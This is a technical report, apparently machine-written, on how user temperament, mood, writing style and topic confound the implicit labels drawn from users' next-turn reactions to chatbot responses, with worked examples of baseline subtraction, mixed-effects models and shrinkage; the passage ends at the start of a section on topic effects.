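# Confounding in next-turn reactions: separating response quality from the user, the topic and the conversation

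## What a next-turn reaction is and what shapes it

A next-turn reaction is what a user's next message shows about how they received the chatbot's previous response. Users may thank the chatbot, correct it, complain, or rephrase their question. Developers want to learn from these reactions because asking for ratings costs money and interrupts the user. They turn the reactions into implicit labels, which are good, bad or neutral marks inferred from the user's behaviour without asking the user. With enough of these labels, a developer can train a reward model, which scores responses, and then use its scores to train the chatbot.

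Developers want the label to track response quality, meaning how well the response serves the request, as judged by a competent reader who can check the facts and has not seen the user's reply. But factors other than response quality also affect that reply.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula that adds up last month's sales, then replies to its answer with "no, that's wrong". The formula may add up the wrong column. Or the formula may be fine, but the user pasted it into the wrong cell and is irritable, and writes something like this after every third answer anyway. The task may be hard because the sheet stores its dates in three formats and nearly any formula would fail on them, so the complaint is fair but gives no reason to think this chatbot is worse than another. Or the user may still be annoyed that the chatbot misread the sheet's layout two turns earlier. A developer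 who sees only the message would mark the formula as bad in all four cases. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, acknowledge that they treat feedback as being about the most recent response, although a user may want an older one revised.

Even a calm and sincere user's reaction may not match the quality of a response, for instance because the user can't judge that quality. In an experiment in *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a small language model worked as a customer-service agent for a customer played by another model, and whether the task had succeeded was visible only in a database that the customer never saw. Of the conversations that an automatic reader classified as ending in acceptance, about 20% had succeeded according to the benchmark's own record (47 of 232 for one agent, 42 of 212 for a smaller one). Real customers may do better than simulated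 ones, but many real requests, such as those for legal advice, also leave users unable to tell whether the response was good.

In the opposite case, a user complains about a response that has little wrong with it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should be vegan. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the recipe was a good answer for other users. They had a language model classify complaints and corrections from real conversations by whether each held a lesson for all future users with the same question. It classified 47.9% as holding one. A human reviewer checked 165 of these classifications and found 86.1% correct, so the figure is rough, but about half of the negative reactions seem to have concerned only the particular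 user or occasion.

### The kinds of reaction, and who labels them

Learning from such behaviour is older than today's chatbots. Park, Li and colleagues (2020), working on Amazon's Alexa, listed the signs of a dissatisfied user in *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback*: interrupting the assistant, cancelling, abandoning the conversation, using frustrated language, rephrasing the request, or opening the next turn with "no, ..." or "I said, ...". Only some of these are next-turn reactions. A user who abandons the conversation sends no next message, so methods that rely on replies cannot detect silent churn (users leaving without saying that anything was wrong).

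For text chatbots, much of the later work uses five categories from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*. Four are negative and one is positive:

- Repeat or rephrase: the user asks for the same thing again, often in new words ("Actually, I wanted...").
- Make aware with correction: the user points out an error and supplies information about how to fix it ("No, I wanted...").
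- Make aware without correction: the user points out an error and leaves it there ("That's incorrect").
- Ask for clarification: the user asks for something the response should have contained, or doubts it ("Are you sure?").
- Positive feedback: the user confirms that the response was good, or says thanks.

The negative categories come from an earlier scheme by Petrak and colleagues, which also had a category for users who ignore an error and carry on. Don-Yehiya and colleagues dropped that category because these users leave no feedback in the text to identify.

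Reactions can be hard to classify. A request for clarification often means that the response was heading the right way, so counting it as negative is a choice. Only someone who has read the earlier request can recognise a rephrasing. A message can also combine praise and complaint, as in one that Liu and colleagues quote: "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step". They found only 5 such mixed turns among 443, so these are a small problem compared with the others.

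To label replies at scale, researchers usually give a language model the whole conversation and a description of the categories, then ask it to pick out the passages that contain feedback and name the category of each. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024) used the open model Mixtral. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label every user turn after the first, and added worked examples to the instructions. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b and replaced the categories with five levels of satisfaction, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. It instructed the model to choose the neutral middle level unless it had strong evidence for another. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the classified feedback to build pairs of preferred and dispreferred responses for training. All these labellers misread some replies, and changing the instructions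 can affect their accuracy considerably.

### Where the conversations come from

Most of the public research draws on two collections of chatbot conversations. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains conversations from people who agreed to share their transcripts in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains conversations from a website where visitors could try 25 models for free and compare them in its Chatbot Arena.

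| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2023 to May 2024 | April to August 2023 |
| Chatbots | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 25 models; Vicuna-13B in about half the conversations |
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 |
| IP addresses | 204,736 | 210,479 |
| Average turns per conversation | 2.54 | 2.02 |
| English share of turns | 53% | 78% |
| Most common requests (English) | help with writing (62% of a sample) | coding and software |
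| User turns that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as toxic | 6.05% | 3.08% (in a sample) |

The users of LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat came for different reasons. Zheng and colleagues say that most LMSYS-Chat-1M users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to test the latest models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the whole collection as evaluation sessions, in which people probe and compare models. WildChat's users were somewhat closer to ordinary users with everyday tasks, but Zhao and colleagues suspect that most belonged to the IT community, that Reddit links brought in certain groups, and that anonymity attracted people with requests they would not make under their own names. The topics also differ. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing both collections, reports a cluster of users writing prompts for the image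 generator Midjourney in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A tester who writes "wrong" may only be noting that the model failed, whereas someone trying to finish a letter still needs a better answer. Findings from one collection may therefore not apply to the other.

Liu and colleagues describe LMSYS-Chat-1M as data from side-by-side comparisons, but Zheng and colleagues collected it from three interfaces, one of which was a plain chat with a single model. In the side-by-side interfaces, the user's next message follows two responses at once, and a complaint may concern only one of them. Zheng and colleagues do not list the interface among the fields for each conversation.

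Neither WildChat nor LMSYS-Chat-1M has user accounts, so comparing the same person across conversations means relying on IP addresses. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) prefers WildChat because it includes location, browser headers and hashed IP addresses, while LMSYS-Chat-1M has little metadata. Even so, the link from address to person is weak. A newer WildChat release holds 4.8 million conversations, which *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) cleaned to 2.5 million from 1.8 million addresses, an average of fewer than 1.4 per address. The paper advises caution about user-level results and discards everything from September 2024 onwards because of huge, irregular spikes in traffic.

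### How thin the signal is

Peng and colleagues sampled 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. gpt-oss-120b classified about 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. The researchers reviewed 200 of the classified messages by hand. Of the neutral ones in that group, about 86% were new requests unrelated to the previous response. The rest were related follow-up questions, which may or may not mean the user was content.

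Other counts are much higher. When Liu and colleagues read 34 WildChat conversations in full and labelled them by hand, they found feedback in 30 of the 34 second user turns. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found 101 cases of feedback in 77 of the 223 conversations they kept for reading, about a third. Part of the gap comes from counting conversations instead of messages, since a conversation has more chances to contain feedback. Thirty-four conversations is also a very small sample. But much of the gap probably comes from how feedback is defined. Liu and colleagues count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback because the first plot evidently fell short, but another reader would call it the next request. The figure of 82% therefore depends on how the labeller separates feedback from new requests, and a developer needs to know how each study did this before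 comparing their rates.

Praise is scarce in all the counts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted by hand 37 cases of rephrasing, 24 requests for clarification, 18 corrections, 13 bare complaints and 9 instances of praise. When they ran their automatic method over the whole collection, negative cases outnumbered positive ones by about 15 to 1. They attribute this to users getting a better answer by correcting a chatbot but nothing by thanking it. That seems right, and it means the ratio of complaints to praise is no guide to the ratio of bad responses to good ones.

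Users also don't reliably complain about errors. In a sample of 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot, annotators had marked 48 errors, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues report only 11 instances of feedback.

### What the reaction depends on

Some notation makes the rest easier to state. Let $k$ be the turn number, so that the chatbot gives its $k$-th response in a conversation and the user then reacts. Write $r$ for the reaction, from negative to positive, and $q$ for the quality of that response. Let $u$ stand for the user, with their temper, expertise and tastes, and also their user baseline, which is how often they react positively or negatively, averaged over the responses they receive. Let $x$ stand for the prompt, including its topic and difficulty. Then

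$$r = f(q, u, x, k) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains, such as a bad night's sleep. A last variable, $s$, equals 1 if any reaction is visible and 0 if none is. The probability that $s = 1$ is the user's reaction propensity for that response. When $s = 0$ the developer does not observe $r$ at all, and a delighted user who moves on to the next task looks just like a resigned one.

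*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model for actions such as copying an answer. In its equation, $Y = Y^* \cdot T$, the user copies the response ($Y = 1$) only if they like it ($Y^* = 1$) and are also disposed to act ($T = 1$). $T$ corresponds to $s$, and $Y^*$ is this user's true preference, which is closer to $r$ than to $q$. Copying can only be a positive signal, so users may have either liked or disliked a response that nobody copied. Written replies are somewhat more informative because they can also contain complaints.

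In a causal diagram, four arrows run into $r$, from $q$, $u$, $x$ and $k$. The developer cares about the one from $q$, and isolating its effect would be fairly easy if there were no other arrows. But users write their own prompts, so an arrow runs from $u$ to $x$, and hard prompts get worse responses, so another runs from $x$ to $q$. Mistakes in earlier turns make later responses worse ($k$ to $q$), and patient users stay for more turns ($u$ to $k$). All of these variables also affect $s$, which is whether the user shows any reaction. A final arrow runs from $r$ to the label, which a language model assigns after reading the user's reply.

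Confounding comes from paths between $q$ and $r$ that start by going backward along an arrow into $q$. One goes back from $q$ to $x$, then forward to $r$. It links quality and reaction in the data even if quality has no effect on the reaction. A longer path goes from $q$ back to $x$, back again to $u$, and forward to $r$.

Three sorts of error follow from the diagram, and each needs a different remedy. Confounding is a false link between response and reaction that arises when something else influences both. If people tend to ask about tax when they are already cross, and the chatbot is poor at tax, bad answers and complaints will go together even if nobody is complaining about the answers. Selection bias arises when the observed reactions come from an unrepresentative set of users, responses or turns. Wang and colleagues point out that people copy good answers to factual questions but rarely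 copy anything from an open-ended chat, however much they enjoyed it, so a developer who counts copies will undervalue the chat. Measurement error is a misreading of the user's reply, as when a labeller takes sarcastic thanks for praise. In a subtler case from the 2024 study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a user asked a chatbot how it worked, got a general explanation, and then asked "Can I make you on my own computer?" The labelling model labelled this a request for clarification, while the human annotator labelled it a new question. A perfect labeller would remove measurement error but not confounding or selection bias.

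### Noise and bias

A user's irritability adds noise to the labels, but it biases them only if it also affects which response the user gets.

Some invented numbers show why. Say an even-tempered user complains about 5% of good responses and 25% of bad ones, and an irritable user about 35% and 55%. The true effect of quality is then 20 percentage points for everyone, and irritability adds 30 on top. If irritable users make up half of those who receive good responses and half of those who receive bad ones, the complaint rates are 20% and 40%, and the gap is the correct 20 points. The irritable users have made the estimate shakier and nothing worse. With 1,000 responses of each kind, all from different users, the standard error is about 2 points. With 100,000 of each it is about 0.2. This is noise, and it averages out. (It averages out over users. Ten thousand messages from the same grump are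 of little help.)

Now let irritable users ask harder questions, so that they make up 80% of the people who receive bad responses and 20% of those who receive good ones. The complaint rates become 49% and 11%, a gap of 38 points. In general

$$\text{gap} = \beta + \gamma\,(p_{\text{bad}} - p_{\text{good}}),$$

where $\beta$ is the effect of quality, $\gamma$ the effect of irritability, and the two $p$'s are the shares of irritable users among those who receive bad and good responses. Here that is 20 + 30 × 0.6 = 38. Sample size does not appear in the formula. A developer with a hundred times as much data gets the same wrong answer with more confidence, and that is bias.

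Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, make the same point with a causal diagram for people who choose between two responses. Their example is a population of medical experts and laypeople. Experts like jargon, and they also ask about niche topics, which draw responses full of it. If users write their own prompts, expertise affects both the responses and the choice between them, and a reward model may learn to favor jargon for everyone. If a researcher assigns the prompts at random, expertise no longer affects the prompt and only adds variation. Comparing two responses also largely cancels out a person's general grumpiness, because it applies to both. A next-turn reaction usually concerns a single response, so it lacks this advantage.

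Noise can do some harm too. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that averaging over different kinds of users can hide differences in what they want. A chatbot that suits the average user may suit experts badly, and averaging over more data won't reveal this.

Peng and colleagues provide the best illustration of what bias does with real reactions. When a chatbot rightly refuses a sensitive request, the user often complains. Peng and colleagues call such complaints noise, but this report counts them as bias, because wanting forbidden content leads a user both to write the prompt that gets refused and to resent the refusal. The team found and corrected about 572 such labels in a dataset of some 186,000. When they retrained their smaller reward model without the correction, accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on benchmark items where a refusal counts as the better response, and rose from 72.0% to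 97.0% on items where a helpful answer does. The model had evidently learned from about 0.3% of the labels to score refusals lower in general. The same number of wrong labels scattered at random would very likely have had no noticeable effect.

If the developer knows the trait, they can compare irritable users with other irritable users, and hard prompts with other hard prompts. This works only where the data overlap. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated two kinds of judge, one concerned with helpfulness and one with harmlessness, and varied how closely each judge's concern matched the type of prompt they wrote. The reward models received the judge's concern as an input. When the match was perfect, all three models in the study still scored just under 55% on the mismatched cases, such as a helpfulness judge given a prompt that seeks a harmful response, where guessing would have scored 50%.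 Accuracy rose as the researchers mixed judges and prompts more evenly. Chat logs lack this mixing because users choose their own questions. If irritable users rarely ask easy ones, the developer can't learn from the logs how those users would have reacted to a good answer to an easy question.

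## Allowing for differences between users

A user's temperament, mood and style of expression can each change an implicit label when the response stays the same. Temperament and mood change the reaction itself, since some people complain more than others whatever they receive, and anyone may complain more in a bad mood. Style mostly changes how a classifier labels the reaction, because people express the same dissatisfaction in different words and the classifier gets some of them wrong. A developer can correct for temperament fairly well, for style with some extra work, and for mood hardly at all.

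### Temperament

In *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations* (Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues, 2022), an Alexa chatbot told users a story about a party and asked questions along the way, such as whether they would have checked on a guest who looked sad. The team used the answers to score 195 users for agreeableness and extraversion, then compared the scores with each user's rating of the conversation, from 1 to 5. More agreeable users gave higher ratings (p = 0.02). More extraverted users did too, but that could have been chance (p = 0.098). Together the two traits explained only 4.5% of the variation in ratings. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the agreeableness score came from only two questions and few disagreeable people chose to hear the story and leave a rating.

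Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Sounding Board*, found a similar pattern in a larger dataset of 160,210 conversations with the chatbot that won Amazon's 2017 Alexa Prize. Users had rated 43% of these conversations. Extraverted, agreeable and open-minded users gave higher ratings, after allowing for the length of the conversation. The correlation between extraversion and rating was about 0.2, which is again about 4% of the variation.

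Newer results are mixed. *Exploring the Effects of Personality in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026) reports no significant overall link between 146 users' extraversion and how much they liked a virtual agent, although extraverts liked introverted agents better. *Vibe Check* (2025), with 150 participants, found several significant but weak correlations between users' ratings and the distance between the user's personality and the agent's, the stronger ones around 0.25. If the match between personalities matters, a user may react more harshly to one chatbot than to another, and no single baseline will describe that user.

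People can be strict judges for reasons other than personality, so a broader measure is the share of variation in ratings that lies between people. In a user study in *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), participants rated short case descriptions. About 8% of the variation left after allowing for the experimental conditions came from some participants being stricter than others. A rating therefore depends somewhat on who gives it, but far more on other things.

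All these studies used ratings, which may be a poor guide to what people say during a conversation. In another set of Alexa Prize conversations, Shalyminov (2020), in *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems*, found that a conversation's rating had a correlation of only 0.11 with the user's positive remarks in it and 0.04 with the negative ones. Differences between users in how readily they complain could therefore be larger or smaller than the differences in how they rate. A developer with user accounts should measure this in their own logs.

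### Mood

There is much less evidence on mood. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, scored the sentiment of messages that 372 Google developers sent to a coding assistant. They name stress and personality as influences on the score but measured neither.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a rater's passing state can push judgments in one direction as well as add noise. This bias arises mainly on prompts where the state matters, and raters who work under the same conditions can share it. Suppose it moves the probability of preferring one response over another from 50% to 53%. In the usual model of such choices, the difference in reward is the log odds, so it rises from 0 to $\ln(0.53/0.47) \approx 0.12$. Training a chatbot against the reward model can amplify even this small difference if it recurs across a whole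 class of prompts.

A user baseline covers weeks or months, so it can't correct for the effect of one bad afternoon. If an outage annoys thousands of users on the same day, the developer can compare reactions within that day or exclude that day's data. Individual bad moods stay in the data, but they do little harm if they are unrelated to what the person asks. Sometimes they are related, since someone trying to fix broken code at 2 a.m. is probably more irritable than usual and asking a harder question.

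### Style, and how a classifier misreads it

Measuring how much dissatisfaction a labeller can detect requires knowing which users were dissatisfied. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 English ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the responses that dissatisfied them. Of 824 user messages, 17.8% followed such a response. The researchers measured how well a classifier ranked those messages above the rest, on a scale where guessing scores 17.8% and a perfect ranking scores 100%. GPT-5.1 scored 25.9% when it saw only the user's message, and 19.9% when it also saw the response. BERT-small, a small model they trained for the task, scored 33.1%. Even that score may be too high, because messages from one conversation could appear in both the training and the test data, which gives a model some chance to learn who was dissatisfied.

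A newer model might do better, but part of the problem is that users' messages don't always show whether they were dissatisfied. One user asked for ten more unusual uses for a brick, got them, and wrote "5 more", but had marked the response as dissatisfying. A Japanese user replied, in effect, "No, that's the one currently airing". Nearly any labeller would count this as a correction, but the user had reported no dissatisfaction. Saito and colleagues note that their data contain very similar messages with opposite labels.

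In English, some methods worked better when they compared a message with the same user's previous one. One method that looks for unusual messages went from 20.0% to 32.8%. The earlier message seems to act as a crude baseline for that user's style. The gain did not appear in Polish (20 conversations), Spanish (6) or Japanese (26), but it's hard to say whether culture or the tiny samples explain this.

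A classifier can also mistake a user's work habits for sentiment. Nam and colleagues found that their classifier often labeled pasted error messages as negative, so developers who pasted logs seemed angrier than those who described the error in words. They had a language model extract the text each person had written and scored only that. After this change, the classifier's labels matched those of human readers for 85% of negative messages, 75% of neutral ones and 69% of positive ones.

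Politeness is a likelier source of error between cultures, and *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) notes that users' politeness towards AI has been studied comparatively little. Taarof, the Persian etiquette of offers and refusals that nobody takes literally, is an extreme case. *We Politely Insist* (2025) includes the example of a hungry guest who claims not to be hungry. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), frontier models fall more than 40% short of native speakers in situations that call for taarof. That result concerns how models behave, and nobody seems to have tested how they label Persian users' reactions. Still, a model that misses the convention in its own replies will probably take a courteous "it's perfect, thank you" at face value. Sarcasm poses a similar problem within English. *Large Language Models for Subjective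 Language Understanding* (2025) cites the BESSTIE benchmark, on which classifiers generalise poorly from varieties such as British English to varieties such as Indian English, especially for sarcasm.

An invented example shows what this does to the labels. Two groups of users each receive bad answers 20% of the time and always object to them, one group bluntly and the other politely. The classifier catches 80% of the blunt complaints and 40% of the polite ones. In both groups it also marks 5% of the reactions to good answers as complaints. If $\pi$ is the true share of bad answers, $s$ the share of complaints that the classifier catches and $f$ the false alarm rate, then

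$$\text{recorded bad rate} = \pi s + (1-\pi) f.$$

For the blunt users this gives 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 20%, and for the polite ones 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 12%. The developer would conclude that the chatbot serves polite people better. The blunt group's figure is right only because missed complaints and false alarms happen to cancel. The polite group's individual labels are also less accurate. About 14% of the answers labelled as fine are bad, compared with 5% in the blunt group.

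Turning the formula round recovers the truth:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{recorded} - f}{s - f} = \frac{0.12 - 0.05}{0.40 - 0.05} = 20\%.$$

But this needs $s$ and $f$ for each group, and the developer can only get them from a sample where the real reaction is known, for instance because someone asked the users. It also corrects the group's average without showing which individual labels are wrong.

### Subtracting the user baseline

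The simplest correction for temperament is to subtract the user's average from each reaction, so that a complaint rightly counts for more when it comes from someone who rarely complains. If complaints count as 1 and everything else as 0, a complaint from someone who complains after 5% of responses becomes 0.95, and one from someone who complains half the time becomes 0.5.

Researchers working with ratings often also divide by the spread of the user's scores. *QoNext* (2025) does this with ratings of model outputs from 1 to 5, so that a person who gives only 3s and 4s counts as much as one who uses the whole scale. This is risky with complaints, because a complaint from someone who complains once in a hundred messages would count about ten times as much as one from someone who complains half the time, and the rare complaint might be a labelling error.

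Even plain subtraction has a catch, which shows up in the earlier example of irritable and even-tempered users. The true effect of a bad response was 20 percentage points, but irritable users received most of the bad responses, and the raw gap came out at 38. Suppose that half of all responses are bad. Irritable users then get bad responses 80% of the time and even-tempered users 20% of the time, and subtracting the baselines gives this:

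| | Complaints after bad responses | Complaints after good responses | User baseline | Bad, minus baseline | Good, minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irritable users | 55% | 35% | 51% | +4 | −16 |
| Even-tempered users | 25% | 5% | 9% | +16 | −4 |

Bad responses now score +6.4 and good ones −6.4, averaged over everyone who received each kind. The gap is about 13 points, so the correction has gone too far. The irritable users' baseline of 51% includes temper and fair complaints about bad responses, and subtracting it removes both.

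Subtraction doesn't fix differences in style either. In the example of blunt and polite users, it brings both groups' averages to zero, but a bad answer still raises the chance of a bad label by 75 percentage points for a blunt user (from 5% to 80%) and by only 35 for a polite one. A reward model trained on these labels will learn about twice as much from what blunt users dislike.

### A term for each user

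The table also contains the remedy. Irritable users complain 20 points more about bad responses than about good ones, and so do even-tempered users. Comparing each user's reactions with that same user's other reactions gives the right answer, provided the comparison takes account of which responses were bad. A regression can do this for thousands of users at once:

$$r_{ui} = \alpha + \beta q_{ui} + b_u + \varepsilon_{ui},$$

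where $r_{ui}$ is user $u$'s reaction to response $i$, $q_{ui}$ is the quality of that response, and $b_u$ is a constant for the user. In a mixed-effects model, the $b_u$ come from a common bell curve whose width the model estimates from the data. The model has this name because it mixes "fixed" effects that are the same for everyone, such as $\beta$, with "random" ones that vary from user to user.

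A developer who is building labels doesn't know $q$, but can replace it with something they do know, such as which version of the chatbot wrote the response. When they train a reward model, they can replace $\alpha + \beta q$ with the reward model's score. They add an offset for each user to this score during training, so that the score doesn't have to account for some people always being annoyed, and drop the offsets afterwards.

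The mixed model assumes that a user's temper is unrelated to the quality of the responses they receive. If irritable users get worse responses, as in the table, the estimate will fall between 38 and 20, and it will be closer to 20 when there are more reactions from each user. Adding each user's average response quality to the model as a variable corrects for this.

The model can also let $\beta$ differ between users, which would in principle account for some users being blunter or more polite than others, but this requires a lot of data from each person. The clinical vignettes study left such terms out because each participant had rated too few items under each condition, and most chat logs contain even less data per user.

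*MemUse* (2026) studies how chatbots use what they remember from earlier conversations. It standardised each user's satisfaction ratings, then fitted a mixed model with a term for each user. Adding that term probably changed little, because standardising had already brought each user's average rating to about zero. One of its analyses uses 48 sessions from 16 users, which may be typical of what researchers can get when they need both a user's identity and their opinion.

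### Users with few reactions

Suppose a new user has sent three follow-up messages, all complaints. A baseline calculated from those messages alone is a 100% complaint rate, and subtracting it reduces every complaint to zero, so the developer loses the only evidence this user provided. The same happens with any user who has sent a single follow-up message, whether or not it is a complaint.

Shrinkage avoids this by pulling each user's rate towards the overall rate, and it pulls harder the less data there is:

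$$\text{baseline}_u = \frac{\text{complaints}_u + m\mu}{n_u + m}.$$

Here $n_u$ is the user's number of follow-up messages, $\mu$ is the overall complaint rate, and $m$ is the prior weight, the number of imaginary average messages added to each user's record. With an overall rate of 17% and a weight of 10, the new user's baseline is (3 + 1.7)/13 = 36%, so each complaint counts for 0.64 instead of 0. If the user complains in all of their first 30 follow-up messages, the baseline rises to 79%.

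The 17% is the share of all follow-ups that were negative in the WildChat sample that Peng and colleagues classified, so $n_u$ has to count neutral messages too. About 94% of the messages that expressed an opinion were negative, so a developer who mixes up the two denominators will get meaningless results.

The weight should also be estimated from data. If a share $\rho$ of the variation lies between users, the right weight is $(1-\rho)/\rho$. For the 8% in the clinical vignettes study, the weight is 11.5, so 10 is a reasonable starting point until the developer has an estimate from their own users. Estimating the weight and the overall rate from the data is called empirical Bayes. *PEBS* (2026) applies it to people who score responses from 0 to 100, because some compress the scale, some stretch it and some start from a different level. The paper notes that a reward model fitted to the pooled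 scores suits an average rater who matches none of the real raters.

How much this correction changes depends on how many messages the logs contain for each user. The Google developers in the study by Nam and colleagues sent about 97 messages each in nine weeks, of which about 80 followed a response. With a weight of 10, such a user's own record makes up almost 90% of the estimate. In the newer WildChat release, with fewer than 1.4 conversations per address, a typical address might have two follow-up messages. The record then makes up about a sixth of the estimate, and nearly every user's baseline is close to the average. That is appropriate with so little data, but the correction then hardly changes anything.

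### When a high baseline is deserved

All of these methods treat a persistent difference between users as a nuisance, but sometimes that difference is the finding. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people to complete retail tasks, such as returning an order, with help from the same agent. They drew the tasks at random from a common pool, and an automatic check decided whether the agent had succeeded. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for white American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people over 55, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. The gap between the dialects remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

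If everyone in this study complained about half of the failures and nothing else, speakers of African American Vernacular English would complain after about 30% of tasks and speakers of Standard American English after about 25%. Subtracting each group's baseline would make the two groups look equally well served. A developer using the corrected labels to decide what to fix would then have no reason to fix the gap in failure rates.

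A high baseline may also come from harder tasks. Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics*, found that younger Bing users looked less satisfied than older ones on all four behavioural measures, including how often people reworded a query. They then kept only the searches where users of every age had entered the same query, seen the same results and ended on the same link. Most of the gap disappeared, so it had probably come from what people searched for. But only 1.2 million of 32 million searches passed this filter, and they were mostly popular and easy ones. The researchers also used a looser method on a broader sample, allowing for the topic and difficulty of the query. Some differences between ages remained, and they couldn't tell whether these reflected satisfaction or something else, such as reading speed.

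A complaint rate alone doesn't show whether a person is hard to please, has hard problems or gets bad service. Developers should compare two responses, or two versions of a chatbot, within users. To find out whom the chatbot serves badly, they need the uncorrected rates, and preferably a measure of success that doesn't depend on anyone's reaction. It makes sense to store both the within-user comparisons and the uncorrected rates.

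### Complaints about taste

Some users complain because they want something different from what most people want. The user who wanted a vegan pasta recipe may have an ordinary complaint rate, so subtracting a baseline doesn't correct for that complaint. Temper adds the same amount to every reaction, whereas a preference makes the user react worse to some responses and better to others. The preference is also legitimate, so the chatbot should learn it for this user without applying it to everyone.

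The filter that Don-Yehiya and colleagues built in 2026 assesses each complaint on its own, so it needs no history of the user. It passed 47.9% of complaints. The rest were not necessarily all matters of taste, because a complaint could fail either by containing nothing to act on or by containing something that didn't apply to everyone. A bare "that's wrong" might fail for the first reason alone. A developer who uses such a filter should probably check the two criteria separately and keep the personal complaints for personalisation.

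How much tastes differ depends on the quality in question. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had a language model summarise the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversations:

| Preference | Share of users | Opposite preference | Share of users | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level answers | 59.8% | Answers a beginner can follow | 24.1% | 16.1% |
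| Full, informative answers | 49.9% | Concise answers | 36.0% | 14.1% |
| Serious, formal tone | 84.5% | Casual, humorous tone | 4.9% | 10.6% |
| Clear structure | 77.1% | Free-form, conversational style | 9.1% | 13.8% |

A chatbot that learns the average tone will suit most people, but there is hardly a typical preference for length. Half of these users want longer answers and over a third want shorter ones, so a complaint that an answer is too long depends almost as much on the person as on the answer.

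### One reward for everyone, or one for each user

Jin and colleagues account for such differences by giving the reward model information about the user. They use one of two methods that they call reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). It first condenses a user's past conversations into a short description, or persona. For each new request, the chatbot generates 64 candidate responses. A reward model given the persona scores them, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses become a training pair. For comparison, they trained a second chatbot on the same requests with a reward model that had no information about the user.

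They tested both chatbots, one trained with personas and one without, on 100 WildChat users with at least ten conversations each. OpenAI's o3 judged whether the new responses suited the user better than ChatGPT's original ones. The chatbot trained with personas won 61.0% of these comparisons, and the one trained without them won 52.7%. The two performed about equally on two standard benchmarks that aren't tailored to particular users, so the personas don't seem to have lowered performance there.

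That is a decent argument for conditioning the reward on the user, but the test somewhat favours this approach. The judge also worked from a model-written summary of the user's history, so training and judging relied on the same idea of what a user wants. Ten human participants preferred the chatbot trained with personas 74% of the time, but they compared it with the model before any of this training. They didn't compare it with the version trained without personas, which is the comparison needed to show whether the personas helped.

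Peng and colleagues instead trained a single reward model for everyone. To test whether the number of users matters, they built pairs of training sets of the same size, one with ten times as many users as the other. At every size, the reward model trained on more users did better. Jin and colleagues found the same with their other method, in which the chatbot rewrites its response after a user complains. Training on data from 1,268 users worked better than training on a similar amount from 10.

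One would expect this if users have baselines. If each user gives $n$ labels and differences between users account for a share $\rho$ of the variation, $N$ labels carry about as much information about the average as $N / (1 + (n-1)\rho)$ labels from entirely different people. With a share of 8%, 10,000 labels are equivalent to about 5,800 independent labels if they come from 1,000 users, and about 1,100 if they come from 100 users. But more users also bring more topics and more kinds of request, and neither experiment separates the two effects. Some of the benefit may come from the variety of questions rather than from differences in users' tempers. Adding users also doesn't remove the bias that arises when irritable people ask harder questions.

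When labels will train one chatbot for everybody, the evidence favours using a few labels from each of many users, plus an offset for each user where the logs allow it. Personas make more sense for people with long histories and for qualities on which tastes differ, such as length. A middle option is to group people with similar preferences and train one reward model for each group. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, did this with paid raters of Reddit summaries and report better results than with a single model. Grouping needs less data per person than personas do, but it helps only if preferences cluster.

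Anyone who tries a personalised reward should first check that it beats a shared one on clean data. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) reran the published code of LoRe, a method for personalised rewards, and found that a formatting difference revealed which response in each pair the user had preferred. Correcting this lowered accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the ordinary reward model LoRe started from.

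## Allowing for the topic, the task and the prompt

An offset for each user accounts for who is reacting, but not for what they asked. The same person may object to one coding answer in four and never object to a poem, even if the poems are no better than the code.

### Why equally good answers draw different reactions

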